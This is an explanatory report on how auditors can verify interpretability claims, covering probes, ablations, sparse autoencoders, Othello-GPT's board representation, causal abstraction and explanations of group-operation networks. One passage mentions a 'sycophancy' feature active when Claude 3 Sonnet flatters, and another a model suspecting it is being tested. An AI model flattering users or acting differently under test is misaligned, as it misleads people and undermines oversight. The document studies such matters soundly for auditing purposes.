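# How auditors can share and verify claims about what neural networks represent internally

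## What a claim about an internal representation says

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights but do not choose them directly, so nobody knows in advance what the network will learn. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of the network to find out what it has learned. Their findings are often claims that some part of the network represents, or stands for, something such as a chess concept, a user's occupation or the language of a text.

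Researchers have made claims about what neural networks represent internally for more than a decade. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace these claims from the manual inspection of single units in image networks, through many studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information present in language models, to methods that by mid-2024 extracted features from models with billions of parameters. They also cite recent calls for claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Those standards are hard to meet while "represents" can mean several different things.

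### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each stage of this computation produces activations, which are vectors (lists of numbers). Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, which is how layers pass information to one another.

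A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that represents a property of the input. For example, a researcher might claim that a direction in the residual stream, written as a vector d of length 1, represents "this text is in French". For any activation x, the dot product d·x measures how far x extends along d. If the claim is right, d·x should be large on French text and near zero on other text.

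A single neuron, one entry in the vector inside a layer, is often a poor unit for identifying a feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron is involved in many features. Language seems to be a partial exception, because the same team also found neurons that fire almost only on French.

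A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. To build a French probe, a researcher runs passages in several languages through the model, records the activations, trains the classifier on some passages and tests it on others. For their probes, Gurnee and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament, averaged the activations over each passage, and limited the classifier to a few neurons, sometimes just one.

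An intervention changes an activation on purpose and lets the rest of the computation run on. To remove the French direction, the researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (d·x) d

This intervention is called directional ablation. Other interventions set a neuron to zero, add a multiple of d (steering), or copy in an activation from another input (patching). Mean ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines formally, replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention using the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

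A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit for German text in which a neuron marks the context as German, and later neurons combine that signal with the preceding tokens to predict specific German sequences.

Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, builds its own list of features. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

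f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f is much longer than x. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction that serves as a candidate feature and still needs a label. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, fed the same sentences in ten languages to three open models. For each dictionary entry, they took its average activation in one language and subtracted its average in the other nine. They treated the entries with the largest difference for French as French features.

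### Five claims about one direction

Someone who writes that a direction represents French may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. A probe can decode from the activations whether the text is French.
2. It does so better than in a null baseline, the same analysis run where the claim should fail.
3. The model uses the direction.
4. The direction stands for French and not for something that tends to accompany French.
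5. Nothing else in the model does the same job.

Showing that a property can be decoded is a low bar, since it takes only a probe that scores well on passages it has not seen. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word "representation". In the loosest sense, anything that reliably varies with a property represents it, so heart rate represents excitement. Success with a linear probe requires a little more, because the information must be in a format that a simple decoder could extract. The signal leaving the retina fails this test for object identity, which only a complicated decoder can recover.

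French shows the weakness of decoding clearly, because the words themselves reveal the language. A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input tokens, and a probe may be able to detect French from that information. If the probe scored 99% on the trained model and 97% on the random one (invented figures), training would account for two percentage points. The evidence for the second claim is therefore the difference between the two scores. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a variant that measures what a representation adds beyond a chosen baseline by comparing a probe given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and the activations.

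Beating the baseline does not show that later parts of the network use the information. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state can carry relevant information in a convenient format and have no effect on behaviour. Only an intervention can show whether it has one. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in a model with 70 million parameters, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while the loss in other contexts hardly changed. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rise was 0.2%. Deng and colleagues removed the top two features for each language and also found a much larger effect on that language than on the others, though the size of the effect varied considerably between layers. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern for several languages in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences that were not used to find the features. Using separate sentences matters because a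 feature chosen for its behaviour on certain sentences will tend to look better on them than on new ones.

A model's ability to do a task does not show that it relies on a particular neuron. Early in training, the model in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* could already predict certain German three-token sequences, but removing the German neuron barely affected those predictions. Later in training, the model had come to rely on the neuron, and removing it more than doubled the loss on those sequences.

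Steering is weaker evidence than removal that a model uses a representation, because a model can respond to a strongly amplified direction without normally relying on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that amplifying a language's features can shift a small Llama model's output towards that language, but may also degrade the text.

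Even if the model uses the direction, the direction might represent Romance languages, accented letters or France as a topic, since removing any of these would hurt French too. Ruling these out requires inputs that separate French from the things that usually occur with it. The French neuron studied by Gurnee and colleagues also fires on French names in text that is not French. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, one of Deng and colleagues' two French features is also among the top two for Spanish, so "French" is too narrow a label for it. But they also found that a French noun activates the French feature less when it follows Spanish words, so the feature tracks context as well as vocabulary.

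A good overall score can hide such errors. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles. But fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test set contained too few section headings to lower the score much.

If representing means only carrying information, a neuron that fires on French text and on French names represents "French text or a French name", and neither response is an error. To call one an error, a researcher has to say what the neuron's activation is for. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore proposed three criteria in 2023, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) restate in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and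 it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent. To test the third criterion in the running example, a researcher would patch activations from a French passage into a run on an English one and predict that the model will err as though the text were French. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. The experiment is useful whether or not the criterion belongs in the definition, because the researcher must predict a particular kind of error, whereas a removal experiment requires predicting only that something gets worse.

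The claim that nothing else does the same job is the hardest to support. Damage after removal does not establish it, since a second component may be doing part of the job. Deng and colleagues found that in some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each separately, which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. The absence of damage is just as hard to interpret. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that in most configurations, about 400 neurons could be removed from one layer without changing the error rate. The 0.2% in the larger Pythia model may mean that the French neuron matters less there, or that other neurons compensate for its removal. An auditor can remove candidates jointly, or train a new probe on what remains after a removal,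 but neither method can rule out a substitute that the search missed. Anyone who deletes a direction to remove an ability is therefore assuming that nothing else in the network can supply it.

### Active concepts, beliefs and goals

All five claims concern a property of the text, but many of the claims that interest safety researchers attribute something like a belief or a goal to the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its propositional attitudes. These are stances such as belief, desire or degree of confidence towards something that can be true or false. The concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is fixed, it matters greatly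 whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Similarly, a French feature could be active when the model judges that the text is French, when it aims to answer in French, or when it processes a sentence about French lessons.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes. In his toy chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods fall well short of this. Sparse autoencoders give an open-ended list, but most entries are concepts rather than attitudes, and some may not even be concepts. For example, the "sycophancy" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters, but a system can flatter without having a concept of flattery. Probes can detect propositions, such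 as whether the key is in the chest in a small text world, but only where the researcher knows the true answer, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

Chalmers defines generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, in answer to the standard objection that software has no mind and so has no beliefs to log. We can say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at another without settling whether it thinks. This seems sensible for auditing, where the question is usually what the system will do, but it does not reduce the evidence a claim needs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires that a belief-like state be accurate, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. A claim that a model suspects it is being tested needs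 this additional support, because the concept of a test is also active in a conversation about school exams.

### Repeating the work, and getting access to the model

Checking a claim can also mean several things. One is reproduction, which means repeating the same analysis on the same model and data. In principle, neural networks are ideal for this because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable. In practice, auditors also need the details of the original experiment, such as the model version. Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on an early version of the Pythia models, which the developers have since updated, so anyone who downloads the current version is studying a different network.

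Replication tests the same claim with new data, another method or another model. The French case has some replication. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) looked for language features by comparing 1,000 English sentences per language with their translations. Its corpus and selection rule differed from those of Deng and colleagues, but both studies used sparse autoencoders from the same public collection, Gemma Scope. A flaw in those autoencoders could affect both results, so the neuron studies, which don't use autoencoders, provide more independent support.

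Robustness to analytic choices is separate from reproducibility, because a finding can reproduce and still disappear under a slightly different specification. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices, such as the layer, the number of features, the kind of ablation and the threshold. Four choices with three options each give 81 specifications, and a published result may report only one. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the type of classifier, the training method and even the random starting point can change what a probe appears to reveal.

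An auditor's access determines which claims they can test. With black-box access, which allows only inputs and outputs, an auditor can find out whether a model handles French but cannot test any of the five claims directly. White-box access is permission to read or change the weights and activations. Reading them is enough for decoding and for some baselines. Tests of use, and the patching and joint removals that bear on the two strongest claims, also require permission to change activations.

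Auditors differ in their access and in what they need to know. Researchers outside the original team work mostly on models with public weights and depend on what that team released. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, examine developers' models on terms the developers agree to. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work. Conformity assessment bodies check products against legal requirements, and much of their evidence is the developer's own documentation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and the French neuron supports their claim. An 8% rise in loss is a respectable finding for a researcher who wants to know how a small model handles languages, but it is little help to an evaluator who must vouch that a monitor on that neuron will catch every French text.

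## The board inside Othello-GPT: one claim, several teams

Othello is a board game played on an 8×8 grid. It starts with four discs in the centre, and two players, black and white, take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A single move can change squares some distance away, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour occupies each square.

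In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on such lists. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither received the rules or any description of the board. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network was memorising games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen sequences was only 0.02%.

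### Black and white, or mine and yours

If the network doesn't memorise games, it may keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, only about six points better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares on the trained network and 25.4% on the untrained one. The team concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a non-linear form.

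They then tested whether the network uses this representation. They took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. If the network relies on the representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 boards, the intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network cannot have learned a response to each unreachable board in training.

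Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfectly accurate. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

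| Labels | Probe | Trained network | Untrained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black / white / empty | linear | 79.6% | 73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| black / white / empty | one hidden layer | 98.3% | 74.6% | Li and colleagues |
| mine / yours / empty | linear | 99.6% | 37.0% | Nanda and colleagues |

For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". Let s be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × s = +1. If the network stores m along one direction and s along another, a linear probe for "mine" can read m directly. A linear probe for "black" needs weights a and b and a constant k such that a·m + b·s + k is positive when m and s agree and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases where they agree gives 2k > 0, and adding the two where they differ gives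 2k < 0, so no such weights exist. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so Li and colleagues' non-linear probe probably worked by reading a linear representation of "mine" and converting it into colours itself.

The conclusion therefore depended on the choice of labels. An auditor using linear probes with the labels "black" and "white" would have reported that Othello-GPT barely represents the board. That conclusion would have been badly wrong even though the measurement was correct, and the auditor could not have identified the missing label from the 79.6% result.

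There is also evidence that the network itself uses "mine" and "yours" in its computation, and that they are not just convenient for the analyst. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions, that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. They also repeated the intervention by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustment. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per board, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

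Their untrained-network baseline is less convincing. Always guessing the most common state of each square at each move was right 61.8% of the time, so a probe at 37% was doing worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a more demanding comparison. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the move list that records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did and how long ago, but never works out which discs change colour. This gives a floor, the score available without tracking the flips. The floor was 80% for black and white, and Garg's linear probe for those labels scored only 74%. For "mine" and "yours" the floor was 81% and the linear probe scored 99%. Garg expresses the result as a share of the available room for improvement:

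(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor)

By this measure, the linear "mine" and "yours" probe recovered 92% of what the floor left unexplained. The non-linear black-and-white probe recovered 45%, but Garg trained it on relatively few positions, and Li and colleagues' published 98.3% would be about 90% on the same measure.

Others have repeated the linear result. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, re-created the probes and reported near-perfect edits using the directions the probes learned. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found an accuracy of 99.4% on 1,000 held-out games. But that study and Garg's both used the network Li and colleagues released, so they confirm the analysis but provide little evidence about whether other networks learn the same thing.

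Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested that by training seven language models on Othello, including T5, Bart, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples, and very similar board features across models. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The claim that a transformer trained on Othello moves learns to encode the board is therefore about as well replicated as any in this field.

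### Many local rules instead of one procedure

None of this explains how the network works out the board. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer cannot update the board one move at a time for a whole game, as a programmer would, because that would take about one layer per move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. In 2024, a group of researchers proposed that the network adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

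Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one such rule. A neuron in an early layer fires when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Discs on B4 and C4 do not guarantee that any disc changes colour, so the rule is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

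To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each one. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the state of particular squares. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then tested whether the network uses these neurons as the trees suggest. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, then set to zero the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average where the first pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 where the second did. Outside the middle of the board, the move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases for the first pattern and 0.76% for the second. Even for the first pattern, then, the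 move stayed above that threshold in over 92% of cases. The team concludes that other mechanisms contribute, and cites work on circuits that track changes of ownership without following rules of this kind.

The local rules are consistent with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. Many of them take the state of squares as input, and the one on A4 writes its result into the board representation that the probes read. The rules are evidence against a more ambitious reading of "world model", in which the network has learned a general procedure for trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board. Probe accuracy cannot distinguish such a procedure from a large enough collection of local rules, because both would produce the same board.

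The board does not seem to be the network's only way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues expected the board to be complete in an earlier layer than the move predictions. From about move 30 onwards, they often found that the predictions were complete first, increasingly so towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet when they edited the board representation in 1,000 end games, the predictions still followed the edited board, with 0.112 errors on average. The network therefore still uses the board late in the game, but the strongest of the five claims in the French example, that nothing else does the same job, seems to fail here.

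### How strong a decoder may be

Li and colleagues' probe may have done one multiplication per square, and a bigger probe could do more. The moves completely determine the board, so as long as the activations preserve the moves, a sufficiently powerful decoder with enough training data can work out the board from the activations, whether or not the network ever did. Success with an unlimited decoder would therefore show only that the activations preserve the moves.

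One check is to probe an untrained network, and researchers now test sparse autoencoders the same way. When Li and colleagues did this, adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the best error rate by only 1.3 points, from 26.7% to 25.4%. A probe of that size evidently could not recover the board from whatever information about the moves the random weights preserved.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on the probe itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might get tag 17 wherever it appears, for no reason at all. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word, so its accuracy on the control task shows how much it can memorise. They define

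selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech score by a tenth of a point. When selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe has exploited, as Barez and colleagues put it, but the property may still be present.

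*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind selectivity, that accuracy on random tags can come only from the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results hint at the same problem. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, which they suggest is because words are easier to identify from the first. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the representation, so comparing it across layers or models is risky.

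A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct a failed answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it. In Othello, the obvious shortcut is detecting who placed each disc, so Garg's floor is more informative than random labels would be.

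### When any network can match any algorithm

Interventions test the network's behaviour and not just a decoder's score, but they have the same problem, because an analyst who wants to change "E6 is mine" must first decide which part of the activations stands for it. Causal abstraction, a formal framework for such tests, makes this choice explicit. The analyst writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and chooses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. The test runs the network on two inputs, replaces those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the first run finish. The analyst makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's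 and the algorithm's outputs agree.

Researchers usually restrict φ to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
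- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information is lost.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select an activation that leads to that output. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network computes. The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt. The team argues that both hold approximately in practice, but acknowledges that at least one fails in some settings.

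Their experiments go beyond the theorem by finding a match even in networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible enough map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on this task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, the algorithm's variables were harder to find in the last layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear maps. A match always exists in theory, but it is not always easy to learn. One algorithm stayed near 50% with every map they tried, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

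Sutter and colleagues give the most useful reply themselves. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. There is no reason to expect a map that works as a lookup table to handle new entries, so testing on new kinds of input should expose many false matches. An ordinary held-out set is not enough, because their maps generalised to unseen examples that used familiar names.

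Another reply is to keep φ linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with linear maps also followed the model's ability fairly closely during training, though they say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. But a search for black and white discs that used only linear maps would have missed the board in Othello-GPT. Some linear maps also find false matches, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, by joining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable. In its example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions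 does not show where in the network a variable is represented.

The Othello result is less exposed to this problem than most. Nanda and colleagues trained their directions only to read the board, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the interventions succeed. Nanda's team then checked whether adding the directions to the network's activations changed its predicted moves. They could still choose which layers to change and how much of each direction to add, but those choices gave them far less freedom to make the test succeed than training the maps would have.

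## Two explanations of one small network, and a test by proof

The teams that studied Othello-GPT largely came to agree about what it represents. Researchers disagreed more sharply about small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task and published contradictory peer-reviewed explanations. A third team later combined the two explanations and tested the combined version by proving a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

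### The task

A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. For example, the six shuffles of three cards form a group, counting the one that leaves the cards in place. The notation ab means the single shuffle with the same effect as a followed by b. If a swaps the top two cards and b swaps the bottom two, then ab turns the order ABC into BCA, while ba turns it into CAB.

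The network receives a and b as arbitrary labels and must output the label of ab. Three cards give 36 pairs of shuffles. Both teams worked mainly with S5, the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards, which gives 14,400 pairs.

The network has a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Each neuron stores a number l(a) for every possible a and a number r(b) for every possible b. It adds the two and applies ReLU. The neuron then adds to the score of each candidate answer c in proportion to a third stored number, u(c):

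score(c) = sum over neurons of u(c) × ReLU(l(a) + r(b))

The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score. The neurons can only add two numbers and discard negative results, so the puzzle is how they combine shuffles.

### Multiplying matrices or ruling out answers

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns shuffles into matrices. In group theory, a "representation" is a rule that assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every operation g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

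On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For each candidate c, it then computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix. In the triangle example, the identity matrix has trace 2, and every wrong answer gives a trace of 0 or −1.

The team found evidence at each stage of the network. In their main S5 network, the traces for two matrix representations, the sign and a 4×4 one called the standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The numbers stored for the inputs lay almost entirely in the 17 dimensions that these two representations span, out of a possible 120. The team could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons. ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons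 they assigned to the standard representation, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the larger parts that carried ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately changed nothing. The team got similar measurements for seven groups and two network designs. They did not work out how the ReLUs perform the 4×4 multiplication.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign of a shuffle, where it is only multiplication by 1 or −1. They proposed that the network works by elimination. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave the top card in place. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into classes of equal size. In this example, each coset contains all the shuffles that send the top card to a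 particular position.

Suppose a neuron tests whether ab sends the top card to the bottom. Let l(a) be 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether a sends the top card to the top, middle or bottom. Let r(b) be −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether b takes the card it puts at the bottom from the top, middle or bottom. The sum l(a) + r(b) is zero exactly when b picks up the card from where a left it, so the top card ends at the bottom. If the neuron fires, the top card must have gone elsewhere, and the neuron raises the scores of all shuffles consistent with that. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Neurons for other cards and places rule out other answers, leaving only one.

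For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's stored numbers. In almost every neuron, the numbers were nearly constant within each coset. Removing the few neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

They also explained why the output scores had looked like traces. In the three-card example, the trace for a candidate c equals the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts these agreements therefore produces scores that follow the traces without multiplying any matrices, so the match between scores and traces could not show which explanation was correct.

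### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues then intervened on the network to test predictions of the coset account. For instance, if the account is right, l(a) and r(b) must cancel, so reversing the signs of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing the signs of both should do no harm. The results matched the predictions.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) ran the same interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot be using the coset method. The table gives average accuracies over 128 networks of each kind.

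| Intervention | S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers stored for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

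Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially informative because the intervention lowered the loss, which the matrix account did not predict, but it also lowered the loss in the modulo 53 networks. The results could have refuted the coset account but were consistent with it, as they were with other accounts. An auditor who is shown a list of successful interventions should therefore ask for a null baseline, as with a probe.

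### What survived of each account

The explanation that Wu and colleagues proposed keeps the main observation of both teams. They found that the numbers a neuron stores for one input have the form

f(g) = p · ρ(g)v

where v is a vector, ρ(g) moves it, and p is a fixed direction along which the neuron measures the result. In the triangle example, v is a corner, and every shuffle moves it to one of the three corners. Measured along a direction parallel to one side, the corners lie at 1, 0 and −1 (up to scale), which are the numbers stored by the neuron in the coset example. The function f is built from the entries of a matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because it has the same value for all shuffles that move v to the same corner. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's stored numbers have both properties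 exactly when they have this form.

Neither earlier account correctly described how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks, all neurons using the same matrix representation share the direction p, and together they cover every pair of vectors from a set that the matrices only rearrange, like the corners of the triangle. Stander and colleagues' account is incomplete, although they claimed to have "completely" reverse engineered the network. It does not specify which numbers a neuron should assign to the cosets, include the constant amounts, or biases, that the network adds to the scores, or explain why each neuron uses only one matrix representation.

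The combined account explains why networks learned one of S5's two 4×4 representations of this kind much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for auditing standards with this dispute. A related dispute, over two circuits for modular addition called the Clock and the Pizza, may have ended similarly, since *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that both are versions of a single mechanism.

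### Turning an explanation into a proof

Agreement with two earlier papers is a weak test, so Wu and colleagues also used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a particular network, and takes less computation than trying every input. It consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

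The explanation determines which shortcuts the program takes. The program must assume that anything the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. A bad explanation therefore gives a low bound, often 0%, but the bound is still true. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but it takes the most computation. A good explanation should give a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation.

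Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. These transformers give far more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. One shorter proof used the fact that the network's output combines a few separate paths. Because of this, correct outputs on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantee correct outputs on the others. This proof took 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. A proof that also relied on attention increasing with the size of the number took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

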